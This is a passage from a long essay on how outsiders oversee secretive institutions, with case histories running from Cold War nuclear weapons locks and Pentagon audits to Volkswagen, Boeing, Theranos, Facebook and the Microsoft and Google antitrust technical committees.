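The Defense Department narrowly interpreted its duty to inform the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. James Ramey, the committee's staff director, complained in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, a paper from about 1960, that the department reported only matters it considered significant, and only after making a final decision. He wrote that the department didn't officially tell the committee about the "two-key" system until the committee asked. Under this system, allies owned missiles that carried American warheads, and an American officer held one of the keys needed for launch.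 The department still classified the system as secret after newspapers had published photographs of it from an official press tour.

The committee benefited from having two agencies to question. In March 1959 its chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, published a Defense Department report which found that fallout from weapons tests was coming down from the stratosphere much faster than the Atomic Energy Commission had predicted. Officials had kept the report classified, supposedly so that the commission could review it, although one commissioner had received a copy the previous December. An agency that controlled all the research could have kept the discrepancy to itself.

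### How inspectors put locks on nuclear weapons

The committee's best-documented success began with a disagreement about who controlled American nuclear weapons in Europe. The law barred foreign governments from possessing them. In 1958 defence officials assured Congress that the nuclear parts would stay separate from allied aircraft and missiles until needed. But in January 1960 NATO's commander decided to keep some allied forces on alert with complete American weapons already on their planes and missiles. The new procedures took effect in July, and nobody had told the committee beforehand.

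At a secret hearing in February 1960, Representative Chet Holifield accepted that an American guard standing beside an allied plane might count as custody. But he argued that the United States gave up possession once the plane took off with the bomb. Anderson thought it gave up possession earlier, when crews loaded the weapon. The State and Defense departments maintained that the arrangements were legal.

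In November and December 1960 Holifield led members of the committee on a tour of NATO bases. They were accompanied by a member of the Atomic Energy Commission and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who was advising the committee. In the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Executive Session* (1962), Holifield told General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that American control was only "token custody" and that for practical purposes the allies had the weapons. One base depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

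The visitors worried about spies, saboteurs and what Holifield called a "Colonel's Revolt", in which rebellious officers might seize a bomb. Agnew suggested an electronic lock that the Americans would control, so that anyone who captured a weapon could not use it. The members took the idea to the Atomic Energy Commission when they got home, and its laboratories began work immediately.

The committee sent its report to President Kennedy early in 1961. It recommended locks for all American nuclear weapons in NATO Europe, along with better communications. It also accused the Defense Department of breaking the law by withholding information until the committee asked for it.

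The Joint Chiefs disagreed, concluding that custody and security were satisfactory, according to a National Security Archive commentary in OpEdNews' *The U S Nuclear Presence*. The Chiefs feared that a device meant to prevent unauthorised use might also prevent authorised use in a war. Engineers first called the devices "prescribed action links", but officials changed this to "permissive action links", which sounded less restrictive.

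Kennedy stopped sending more nuclear weapons to the allies while his officials studied the problem. By May 1962 he had decided to resume, and his aides briefed the senior members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (*White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy*, 1962). In June his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out a crash programme to fit locks to weapons in Europe, in papers catalogued in Rizzuto's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (2018). The administration asked Congress for an extra $23.3 million to develop and produce the locks.

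By September the committee thought the administration was going too far. Holifield objected to locks on weapons aboard American ships because he thought theft was unlikely there and the locks could well cause delay. Lemnitzer agreed, and warned that if an attack destroyed a headquarters or its communications, American forces might be unable to use their own weapons. He nonetheless told the committee that its close look at NATO had been "very helpful".

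This is much stronger oversight than a hearing that follows a newspaper exposé. Holifield and his colleagues inspected the bases before anyone had stolen or misused a weapon, and they brought a scientist who could recognise the danger and propose a remedy. Agnew's laboratory worked for the Atomic Energy Commission, but he did not depend on the commanders whose bases he was inspecting. The remedy was also durable, because a lock in the weapon does not rely on officers remembering a custody rule or interpreting it as intended, and it keeps working after the officials who demanded it have retired. Later American weapons carried more advanced versions of the lock.

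The committee succeeded partly because Kennedy had just taken office and was already reviewing the country's nuclear strategy, which made him unusually receptive to its report. The committee had also learned of the alert procedures late, despite its legal right to current information. In this case, it achieved more by visiting the bases than by relying on that right.

### Watchdog and promoter

Critics accused the committee of promoting the nuclear industry it was supposed to oversee. The committee pressed for more plutonium production, and in the budget for 1959 Congress authorised $145 million for a new reactor at the Hanford plutonium site. Two committee members, Anderson and Representative Melvin Price, gave their names to a 1957 law that limited the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. Ramey left the committee's staff in 1962 to become one of the atomic energy commissioners it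 oversaw.

The committee's strengths made this problem worse. Members served for many years and became experts, but they came to see the success of atomic energy as partly their own. Because one committee handled nearly all the legislation, other members of Congress had little chance to develop their own expertise or challenge its judgement. The committee also did much of its work in secret. Holifield assured Lemnitzer that it had sought no publicity for its findings on NATO. This discretion probably helped the committee win the general's trust, but it meant that voters could not judge its work.

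The committee published the fallout report, which a captured committee would be unlikely to do. Its record suggests that it was tougher when it had no programme of its own to protect, as with NATO's alert procedures, than when it oversaw the reactor industry, which it had spent years helping to build. Congress abolished the committee in 1977 and divided its responsibilities among several others. This reduced the danger of one committee becoming the industry's champion, but it also broke up the most expert group of nuclear overseers Congress had ever had.

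### Special access programmes

The Defense Department now places its most sensitive weapons work in special access programmes, which restrict information more tightly than ordinary secret or top secret classification. A person needs permission for the particular programme as well as a security clearance. Federal law sets out what information Congress receives about these programmes.

| Type of programme | What the public may know | Who in Congress learns about it |
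|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | That it exists, but not its sensitive details | The armed services and appropriations committees, through yearly reports |
| Unacknowledged | Nothing | The same committees, through classified reports |
| Waived | Nothing | Only the chair and senior minority member of each of those committees, usually in person |

The department must normally notify these committees and wait 30 days before starting a new programme. The defence secretary can waive the usual reports if they would harm national security. The few legislators then told about the programme face much the same difficulties as the eight told about the most sensitive covert actions.

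The department's internal overseers should have an easier time. *DoD* (2017), a commentary from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a directive that gives the department's senior intelligence oversight official "complete and unrestricted access" to intelligence activities, including special access programmes. The directive also forbids agency heads to punish staff who report questionable conduct. The federation noted that outsiders could not easily tell how well the system worked. The directive covers intelligence activities, so it does not guarantee an independent check on a secret aircraft's cost or design.

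### The A-12

The Navy's A-12 shows how the officials in charge of a secret programme, as well as Congress, can be misled about it. The A-12 was a stealthy carrier attack aircraft that the Navy developed as a special access programme. In 1988 the Navy gave McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics a fixed-price contract with a ceiling of about $4.8 billion, and the companies had to absorb any costs above that.

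By early 1990 the A-12 programme was well behind schedule, and the companies' cost reports pointed to a large overrun. A cost analyst in the defence secretary's office also expected one, but the warning did not reach the secretary, Dick Cheney. In April, after a review of major aircraft programmes, Cheney told Congress that the A-12 was sound. About five weeks later, the companies told the Navy that they would miss the date for the first flight and exceed the price ceiling by more than they could afford.

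The Navy asked one of its senior lawyers, Chester Paul Beach, to find out what had gone wrong. He concluded that the programme manager had relied on something close to a best-case estimate, although the cost data supported a much worse one, and that senior officials had failed to challenge it. Beach attributed this partly to pressure on managers to keep their programmes alive, and he expected similar failures unless that culture changed. The Navy disciplined officers responsible for the programme, so they could not count on escaping punishment, as officers can in Feaver's model. They may have thought that admitting the overrun would endanger their careers more than staying silent.

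Unlike the Manhattan Project, the A-12 had a basic problem that people could understand without being physicists, because the overrun was visible in ordinary cost reports. But secrecy limited how many people could examine those reports, and those who did had reasons to be optimistic. More briefings from Cheney would not have helped the congressional committees, since he was passing on the same mistaken account. The committees needed direct access to the cost data or to the analyst who had interpreted it correctly.

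Cheney cancelled the A-12 in January 1991, saying nobody could tell him what it would cost. The Navy had paid about $2.7 billion and received no aircraft. It demanded about half the money back, on the grounds that the companies had failed to meet their contract. The companies sued, arguing in part that the government had withheld what it had learned about stealth technology from earlier secret aircraft.

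Secrecy then obstructed the courts too, because the government said that litigating this argument would expose state secrets. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that neither side could collect from the other on that dispute if judges could not hear the companies' defence. The case lasted 23 years, far longer than the programme, until the parties settled in 2014. The companies agreed to provide the Navy with aircraft and other benefits worth $400 million.

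### What the auditors find now

Congress has better information about ordinary weapons programmes than about secret ones. GAO, Congress's audit agency, has examined the costliest ordinary programmes every year for more than two decades. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 programmes on which the Pentagon expects to spend more than $2.4 trillion. Of the 72 major programmes with cost data, 46 had become more expensive over the past year, 16 had become cheaper and 10 had not changed in cost.

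On current schedules, major programmes will take an average of just over 12 years from their start to deliver a usable capability. That is probably too optimistic, because the average leaves out six programmes that have yet to set a new delivery date, mostly because of long delays. Eight others have postponed important tests or production decisions without moving their delivery dates, leaving less time for the same work.

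Auditors have often identified the causes of problems long before officials acted. In 2019 GAO warned that the developers of a new control system for GPS satellites were not taking enough account of the people who would use it. By late 2025, when the Air Force's head of acquisition recommended cancelling the system, it had taken over 13 years and cost more than $7 billion. The Defense Department has created a faster route for programmes that should take no more than five years. Of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with several technologies that were not ready.

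GAO is good at discovering problems but much less successful at getting the department to fix them. The department has agreed with many of GAO's recommendations without fully carrying them out. GAO can publish its findings but cannot stop programmes, and Congress often keeps funding them. GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) concluded that the costliest weapons programmes had wasted billions since 1990, often without delivering anything usable. These programmes might have done even worse without the audits, but the reports cannot show how much worse.

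The yearly assessment also leaves out classified programmes, which account for a substantial share of the armed forces' spending. A programme like the A-12 would be missing from its totals today. Nobody can tell from these figures whether secret programmes run later or further over budget than unclassified ones.

The department's own accounts are less reliable than its weapons data. It has failed every full financial audit since the first in 2018, including its ninth in a row in November 2026. An official told Stone (2026), in *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organizing finances*, that for the first time a majority of its units had passed. The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026) puts the number at 14 of 25. These units hold 56 per cent of the department's assets. Officials blame old and weak financial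 systems, some running on 50-year-old code, and hope to obtain an audit opinion on the whole department in the 2028 financial year.

A failed audit usually means that the department cannot produce records good enough for auditors to confirm its figures. It does not by itself show that anyone stole money, but it does make oversight harder, because legislators cannot easily trace money through accounts that the department itself cannot verify. The department also plans to replace the 25 separate audit opinions with eight, which may be sensible but will make the number of passes harder to compare with earlier years.

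### Fewer people to test the weapons

In 1983 Congress created an independent testing office inside the Defense Department to establish whether weapons work, which cost and accounting audits cannot do. The office's director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop any work the law did not require and to cut its civilian staff. The office lost nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

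The department said the cuts to the office's staff would save money. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon*, cited sources who said Hegseth made the cuts partly in response to the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, President Trump's proposed missile defence system.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list in 2025. The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. GAO reported that the loss of expertise, including in electronic warfare, made the armed forces more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults.

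The list itself had shrunk. Scanlon (2026) reported in Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that it had contained between 237 and 266 programmes in each year from 2021 to 2024. Some programmes left it for ordinary reasons, such as finishing their tests, and the office decided that others no longer needed its attention. Scanlon also reported that the list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on the department's faster route, although the office had received $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them.

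Terrill (2026) writes in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that two members of Congress objected in August 2026 to the office's removal of all its public reports from its website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross also complained, in a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), that the department had given no analysis to justify the reorganisation.

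GAO had identified a greater risk, but no weapon that reached troops with a fault because of the cuts. Such a case may take years to appear, since a weapon can sit in storage or be used only lightly before a war exposes its weaknesses. Meanwhile, a smaller testing office will probably document fewer faults even if the weapons are no better.

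## Case histories: firms with hidden technology

Regulators of private firms can often keep a product off the market, a power that the Pentagon's testers lack. But these regulators often rely on tests that the firms run or documents that the firms write.

### A car that recognised the test

A carmaker needs a certificate from the EPA before it can sell a model in the United States, and California's Air Resources Board runs its own approval process. In the official emissions test, the car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds while instruments measure its exhaust. Volkswagen installed software that detected the test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. The software ran the pollution controls at full strength during the test and weakened them on the road. As a result, the cars on the road emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen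 oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

Regulators could see the test results and Volkswagen's description of its pollution controls, and both looked acceptable. The company sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

The researchers who exposed the scheme found it by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hoped to show European regulators that diesel cars could meet strict American emissions limits in everyday driving. For less than $100,000, it hired a small team at West Virginia University, which put portable instruments in two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them on public roads. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit, but one Volkswagen exceeded it by 15 to 35 times and the other by 5 to 20 times.

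Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014, according to F&I and Showroom, a trade magazine. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that the company denied using a "defeat device" when regulators confronted it, and did not admit the truth until September 2015. In the meantime it blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but when California's engineers tested the cars again, they found that the update had made little difference.

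By then Volkswagen needed the regulators' approval to sell its 2016 diesel models. In its first notice of violation, the EPA said Volkswagen admitted to the device only once it was clear that neither agency would approve those cars without an adequate explanation. The EPA was describing its own success, and its account leaves out help from inside the company. According to the statement of facts that accompanied Volkswagen's guilty plea, an employee told California's officials in August 2015, against his supervisors' instructions, that the cars behaved differently on the road than in tests.

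Still, the regulators' power to withhold approval probably mattered a good deal. The university's measurements proved that something was wrong, but Volkswagen could keep offering innocent explanations while it went on selling cars. Once the regulators withheld approval, the company lost sales for as long as its explanations failed to convince them.

Volkswagen's admission was incomplete. On 2 November 2015 the EPA accused the company of using similar software in larger diesel engines. Less than three weeks later, Volkswagen officials told the agency that the software was in every 3-litre diesel model the company had sold in the United States since 2009, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

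Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to conspiracy, importing cars using false statements, and obstructing justice by destroying documents about the scheme. It paid $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties and accepted an outside monitor. Prosecutors also indicted six executives and employees. The Los Angeles Times put the total cost to the company at about $21 billion, more than 200,000 times the value of the university's contract.

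The scandal also helped change the tests. The EPA began adding unpredictable tests to catch defeat devices. The European Union has required new car models to pass a test on public roads since 2017, though it had begun developing that test before the scandal. Since 2020 the European Commission has also been able to test cars already on sale itself and fine their makers directly. A carmaker can still design for the conditions it expects, but it no longer knows the exact pattern of speeds in advance.

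### Boeing's employees as the regulator's representatives

Volkswagen deceived an outside tester, whereas much of the checking at Boeing happened inside the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve the design of every airliner, but it lets employees of large manufacturers do much of the certification work. Boeing's employees represented the FAA when they did this work, but Boeing paid them.

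The FAA has decent reasons for delegating certification work to manufacturers. It could not easily hire enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, and the people who understand a new design best usually work for the company that made it. If the manufacturer handles routine matters, the regulator's specialists can concentrate on the dangerous ones. But somebody has to decide which matters are dangerous, and on the 737 MAX the FAA depended largely on Boeing for the facts behind that decision.

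The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. To make it feel the same to pilots as the previous model, Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. According to Fortune (2020), a single faulty sensor triggered MCAS in both crashes that followed, and the software then pushed the nose down repeatedly. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and concluded that the condition could be catastrophic.

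Boeing did not give the FAA that result. It also chose not to classify MCAS as safety-critical, and the House Transportation Committee said it did so to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training, according to Good Morning America. The minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting record a warning that describing MCAS as a new function might lead to both. In 2016 Boeing made the software more powerful and let it operate at lower speeds. The FAA officials who set training requirements did not know about this change when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials, though a jury later acquitted the only one to stand trial.

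A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines one in March 2019. Together the crashes killed 346 people.

The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, but many of its findings rest on Boeing's and the FAA's own documents.

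Some of the failures occurred even though the FAA had the relevant information. FAA managers had overruled the agency's own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software because it judged that a warning to pilots would be enough in the meantime. The second crash happened about three months after that estimate.

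Regulators then grounded the MAX, which did not carry passengers in the United States again for more than 20 months. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. The same law gave the agency a say over which company employees could act on the FAA's behalf, and set penalties for supervisors who interfere with them. The FAA had taken back responsibility for issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX, and began returning part of that work to Boeing only in September 2025.

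The FAA still delegates work to manufacturers because it has neither the staff nor the expertise to do it all. The reforms make it harder for a manufacturer to legally hide a feature like MCAS, but they do less to stop managers from overruling their own experts.

### What Boeing's directors did not ask to hear

Boeing's board could also have acted as a check, and shareholders later sued the directors for failing to do so. Most large American companies are registered in Delaware, where courts have held that directors have a duty to monitor their companies. Under a 1996 decision called *Caremark*, directors are liable if they act in bad faith by failing to set up any system for reporting serious risks to the board, or by ignoring the reports they receive through it.

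Shareholders rarely won these cases. Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* notes that courts often describe the claim as possibly the hardest in corporate law to prove. A 2019 decision, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, made it somewhat easier to prove. The case concerned an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. The Delaware Supreme Court held that food safety was "mission critical" to such a company, so its board had to make a real effort to monitor safety. Courts later applied the principle to a drug developer that had broken testing rules and to a vehicle parts maker with unreliable accounts.

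On 7 September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let most of the case against Boeing's directors proceed. According to The D&O Diary (2021), she found that the shareholders had plausibly alleged both that the board had no system for overseeing safety before the first crash and that it ignored warnings between the first crash and the second. No board committee had specific responsibility for aircraft safety, and managers had no regular duty to report on it. The directors treated the Lion Air crash largely as a public relations problem. Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* records that Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers.

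The shareholders knew all this because Delaware law lets them inspect a company's records if they have a credible reason to suspect wrongdoing. Boeing handed over more than 630,000 pages. The lack of safety reports among the board's papers helped the shareholders most. This gap was stronger evidence than usual because Boeing had an obvious interest in producing any proof that its directors had discussed safety. Such gaps are usually weak evidence, since records may have been lost or never made.

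Zurn was ruling on allegations that were never tested at trial. The directors settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra, but insurers paid, so the directors themselves were barely punished. The crashes had cost Boeing about $22.5 billion by 2020, according to Quimbee's *In re Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, so the settlement recovered about 1 per cent of the loss.

The ruling probably had more effect as a warning. A board whose company's products could kill customers now has a strong legal reason to put safety on its agenda and keep minutes showing that it did. Boeing had already created a board safety committee in 2019. In the settlement it also agreed to appoint another director with safety experience and an ombudsman for employees who do certification work.

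The duty gives the public only modest protection. It is meant to protect the company and its shareholders, so courts usually apply it only after a disaster has cost the company money. Directors can also satisfy much of it by having a reporting system and paying attention to it, even if they misunderstand the reports. Duchin's finding that outside directors did harm at firms that were hard to understand suggests that such misunderstandings could easily happen. In March 2025 Delaware narrowed the records that shareholders can normally demand, mostly to formal papers such as minutes. Under the new rule, Boeing's shareholders could still have shown that safety was missing from the minutes, but they might have found it harder to learn what managers knew.

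### An eminent board at Theranos

Theranos claimed its devices could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Investors valued the company at $9 billion in 2014. Around that time, its directors included two former secretaries of state, Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, a former defence secretary, and several retired senators and military commanders. One of the senators had been a heart surgeon and another director had led the Centers for Disease Control, but the board had no specialist in laboratory testing.

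Theranos's board also had very little power. The founder, Elizabeth Holmes, held a majority of the votes until she gave up that control in a settlement of fraud charges, according to the SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018). A director who grew suspicious could have asked questions or resigned, but could not have dismissed her. A board of pathologists could not have dismissed her either, though they might have asked to see the devices compared with ordinary laboratory machines.

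Theranos's shares did not trade publicly, so short sellers and analysts had little reason to investigate, and scrutiny was left to employees. One of them, Tyler Shultz, a director's grandson, saw the company's devices fail quality checks. He complained to Holmes and to his grandfather, who at first believed Holmes. Shultz resigned and became a source for John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal*. Theranos's lawyers pursued him, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal defence.

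In October 2015, according to Time, Carreyrou reported that Theranos ran most of its tests on traditional machines made by other companies, and that former employees doubted the accuracy of its own device, the Edison. Theranos called the reporting inaccurate. Holmes responded on television that people first think you are crazy, then fight you, "and then all of a sudden you change the world", according to KQED.

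Another former employee, Erika Cheung, had written to the federal agency that inspects laboratories. Its inspectors found that Theranos's quality-control tests had failed at alarming rates, and in early 2016 they concluded that the company's laboratory in Newark, California, put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Theranos cancelled two years of results from its devices. The agency revoked the laboratory's licence and banned Holmes for two years from running any laboratory.

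An inspector who visited in 2013 discovered none of this. According to Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood*, she saw the laboratory with the commercial machines but not the one downstairs where Theranos kept its own. The later inspectors had much the same powers, but they knew from Cheung's letter where to look.

The SEC accused Holmes and Theranos's former president, Ramesh Balwani, of raising more than $700 million through false statements. In 2022 juries convicted both of fraud, and each received a sentence of more than 11 years in prison. The rules under which Theranos had sold its tests changed less. The Food and Drug Administration had mostly not regulated tests that a single laboratory designed and ran. It tried to end that practice in 2024, but a federal court struck down its rule the following year.

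### Facebook and the assessor it hired

In 2012 the FTC settled eight charges that Facebook had violated its users' privacy, including by misleading them about how much control they had over their data. The FTC's 20-year order forbade such deception and required Facebook to have an outside professional assess its privacy programme every two years and report to the FTC. Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC).

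In 2014 a researcher used a personality quiz on Facebook to collect data about the people who took it and their friends, up to 87 million people. He passed much of it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook learned of this in December 2015 from a report in the *Guardian* and told the firm to delete the data, but it did not tell the users affected.

PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively in the two years to February 2017. The FTC released only a redacted copy of the assessment, so it is unclear whether Facebook had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica. In March 2018, the wider public learned what had happened when journalists published the account of Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee.

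PwC could have reached its conclusion honestly. In such an assessment, a company's managers describe their controls and the assessor checks whether they operate as described. If the controls don't cover what outside apps do with the data they collect, they can all work perfectly while the data leaks. Many auditors in Gujarat made up passing results, but a paying client can get much the same benefit without fabrication by influencing what the assessor examines.

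In 2019 Facebook agreed to a record $5 billion penalty and a new order. The FTC (2019) said that the privacy assessor must now rely on its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, not mainly on what managers assert. Facebook still pays for the assessments but may not mislead the assessor, whom the FTC can remove. A committee of independent directors now oversees privacy and hears from the assessor directly.

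In his *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019), one member of the FTC argued that the violations followed directly from Facebook's business of selling advertising based on its users' behaviour. On that view, a better assessor would observe the next violation without reducing the company's reasons to commit it. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) also protected individuals by resolving all claims that Facebook's officers and directors had broken the 2012 order before June 2019. Executives therefore had little to fear personally. The penalty, though enormous, was about 9 per cent of the company's revenue in the previous year.

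The new assessor seems to have reported more than the first. In May 2023 the FTC said the assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme serious enough to put the public at risk. The FTC proposed tighter restrictions, including a ban on profiting from the data of users under 18. The company, by then called Meta, fought them in court. The assessor's findings are some evidence that independent testing uncovers more than management's assertions do, though Facebook's conduct may also have given the new assessor more to find.

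### Reading the company's own words

None of these regulators routinely read the company's internal email. Courts in antitrust cases can read it, because each side can force the other to produce documents and question its witnesses under oath. This is slow and expensive, but it gives judges evidence that the company wrote for its own use.

In the case that the Justice Department and a group of states brought against Microsoft in 1998, internal documents helped prove what the company intended. Programs written in the Java programming language could run on any operating system, which threatened the dominance of Windows. Microsoft offered developers Java tools for writing programs that would work properly only on Windows, and let them believe the programs would work on other systems too. The strategic objective in one internal plan was to "kill cross-platform Java". In 2001 a federal appeals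 court cited that plan when it held that Microsoft had illegally maintained a monopoly.

The US government sued Google over its search engine in 2020, and Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly. Google paid Apple and others to make its search engine the default on their devices. It claimed that users simply preferred its product, but Mehta could compare that claim with the company's internal documents. Google had estimated that it would lose 60 to 80 per cent of its searches on iPhones and iPads if it were no longer the default there. In another internal study, it concluded that it could make its results significantly worse without losing search revenue.

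But Google had also learned from Microsoft's experience. It trained employees to avoid words such as "market" in writing, encouraged them to copy lawyers into sensitive messages, and for years let most internal chats be deleted automatically after 24 hours. Mehta wrote that Google had taught its staff, "rather effectively", not to create bad evidence. He declined to punish the company for the deleted chats because he could decide the case without them.

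An overseer who relies on internal documents should therefore expect them to become less informative. Rules about which records a company must keep have to be in place before an investigation starts, and the penalty for destroying those records has to exceed the company's gain from doing so.

### The committee inside Microsoft

An antitrust order to stop discriminating against rival software is hard to enforce if only the company's engineers can tell whether its code complies. In the Microsoft and Google cases, the courts appointed technical committees, which are small groups of outside experts who work under a court judgment and have access to the company's technology.

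| | Microsoft | Google search |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment | November 2002 | December 2025 |
| Members | Three | Five |
| Selection | Microsoft chose one and the government another; those two chose the third | The parties nominated three; those three chose the other two |
| Who pays | Microsoft | Google |
| Access | Source code, documents and staff | Source code and algorithms, under confidentiality rules |
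| Testimony | Members generally could not give evidence | Nobody can require members to give evidence |
| Planned length | Five years, later extended to more than eight | Six years |

The Microsoft committee had an office on the company's campus. It handled complaints and tested products, and its members could interview employees and read the Windows source code. Few overseers have had such good access to a company's technology. The committee reported its findings to government lawyers, who held their own compliance meetings with Microsoft. The Department of Justice described these as two-day sessions at the Redmond headquarters, where Microsoft reported on matters such as staff training and its handling of complaints.

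In return for this access, the committee accepted strict confidentiality. It could not publish its findings, and the government could not use its members as witnesses. This made it easier for engineers to speak freely, but government lawyers who wanted to prove a violation had to collect the evidence again by other means. *United States of America et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2007), a progress report to the court, records that the parties agreed to an exception, under which Microsoft would let the committee testify about one part of its work if a dispute arose.

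The committee was good at finding things that a lawyer would have missed. When it analysed Windows XP, it found two behaviours that might break the judgment. In one, shortcuts that a user had made to a Microsoft program stayed on the computer after the user turned off access to that program. This mattered because the judgment was meant to let users and computer makers replace Microsoft's programs with rivals', and small defaults of this kind affect which program people use. The committee also tested the finished versions of Windows Vista and Internet Explorer 7, so it did not have to rely on Microsoft's account of them.

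The committee had much less success with the main remedy. Microsoft had to license the protocols, or technical rules, by which Windows computers communicate with servers, so that other companies could build servers that worked with Windows as well as Microsoft's own did. Licensees needed accurate documentation, and the committee kept finding errors in what Microsoft supplied. In 2006 the government reported that Microsoft had been unable to use the committee's work to improve the documentation in reasonable time. Microsoft also offered licensees access to the server source code, and the parties agreed to extend the licensing provisions of the judgment. The court later extended most of the rest. The committee had identified the problem years before Microsoft corrected it, much as GAO does with problems in weapons programmes.

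The documentation eventually improved. The Justice Department later reported that 50 companies had licensed patents for the protocols and that people had downloaded the documents more than 512,000 times. Oversight ended in May 2011. Digital Trends' *Federal antitrust oversight of Microsoft formally ends* said that Microsoft in theory no longer had to prove its good behaviour to the government. Microsoft still publishes the documentation, 15 years after court enforcement ended.

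Windows kept its dominance of personal computers throughout. People still disagree about whether the judgment helped newer companies such as Google by making Microsoft more cautious, and the committee's work can't settle the question. The committee's record is good evidence that outsiders with enough access and skill can check complicated software, but not that such checks restore competition.

### Where the Google remedies stand

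In September 2025 Mehta chose remedies for Google that depend heavily on technical supervision. Google must share some of its search index and data about users' searches with approved competitors, and supply them with search results and text advertisements. Its contracts are also restricted, with default agreements limited to one year, as Sharma (2026) explains in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*. The contract limits took effect on 3 February 2026. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for default positions altogether.

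The rest has moved slowly. Mehta appointed the first three members of the technical committee on 21 January, but they could not begin work until 30 March because the parties were still negotiating their contracts, confidentiality and legal protection. According to the Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), filed on 4 May, the agreement giving the committee access to source code and algorithms was still unsigned. Google had sent its first draft in mid-April. The committee had also asked to interview a Google employee about data security so that it could plan how to protect the information it received, but a month later Google had not named anyone. The government did not expect competitors to receive data before late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027.

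Some delay was reasonable. The judge had allowed about a year to set up the committee, and careless sharing of people's searches could do serious harm. But the judgment lasts six years, so Google benefits from each month of preparation whether or not it intends to obstruct. Starting the six years only when competitors first receive data would remove that advantage.

Google pays for the committee and its staff but does not control the budget, which the government has to approve. This arrangement is closer to Gujarat's central pool than to Facebook's contract with PwC. Google can still dispute payment procedures and how much it may know about the people the committee hires. Its lawyer also objected to proposed three-year terms for members and suggested one-year terms, which would give members more reason to avoid conflict because they would need reappointment every year.

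Google also wanted to see everything from other companies that the committee had considered in making a recommendation. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) of 29 May limited this to material on which a recommendation relied. Mehta worried that rivals would say less to the committee if they expected Google to read it automatically. Alarm oversight of any powerful company has this difficulty, because the people best placed to complain often depend on the company for business. In June Mehta nonetheless said that Google deserved more information about the committee itself, and warned against letting their disputes become a "battle royale", as May (2026) reported in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*.

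Finding independent experts is hard too. Members and staff may not work for Google or its competitors while they serve or for a year afterwards. The judgment counts makers of generative AI products as competitors, and in August the parties proposed a list that included Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, according to the Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026). The rule prevents experts from going easy on a future employer or taking Google's secrets to a rival. But it also bars them from many of the best jobs in their field, which will discourage some of the people who understand the technology best. The court can grant exceptions. Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly* reports that the last two seats went to a Yale professor and a technology executive.

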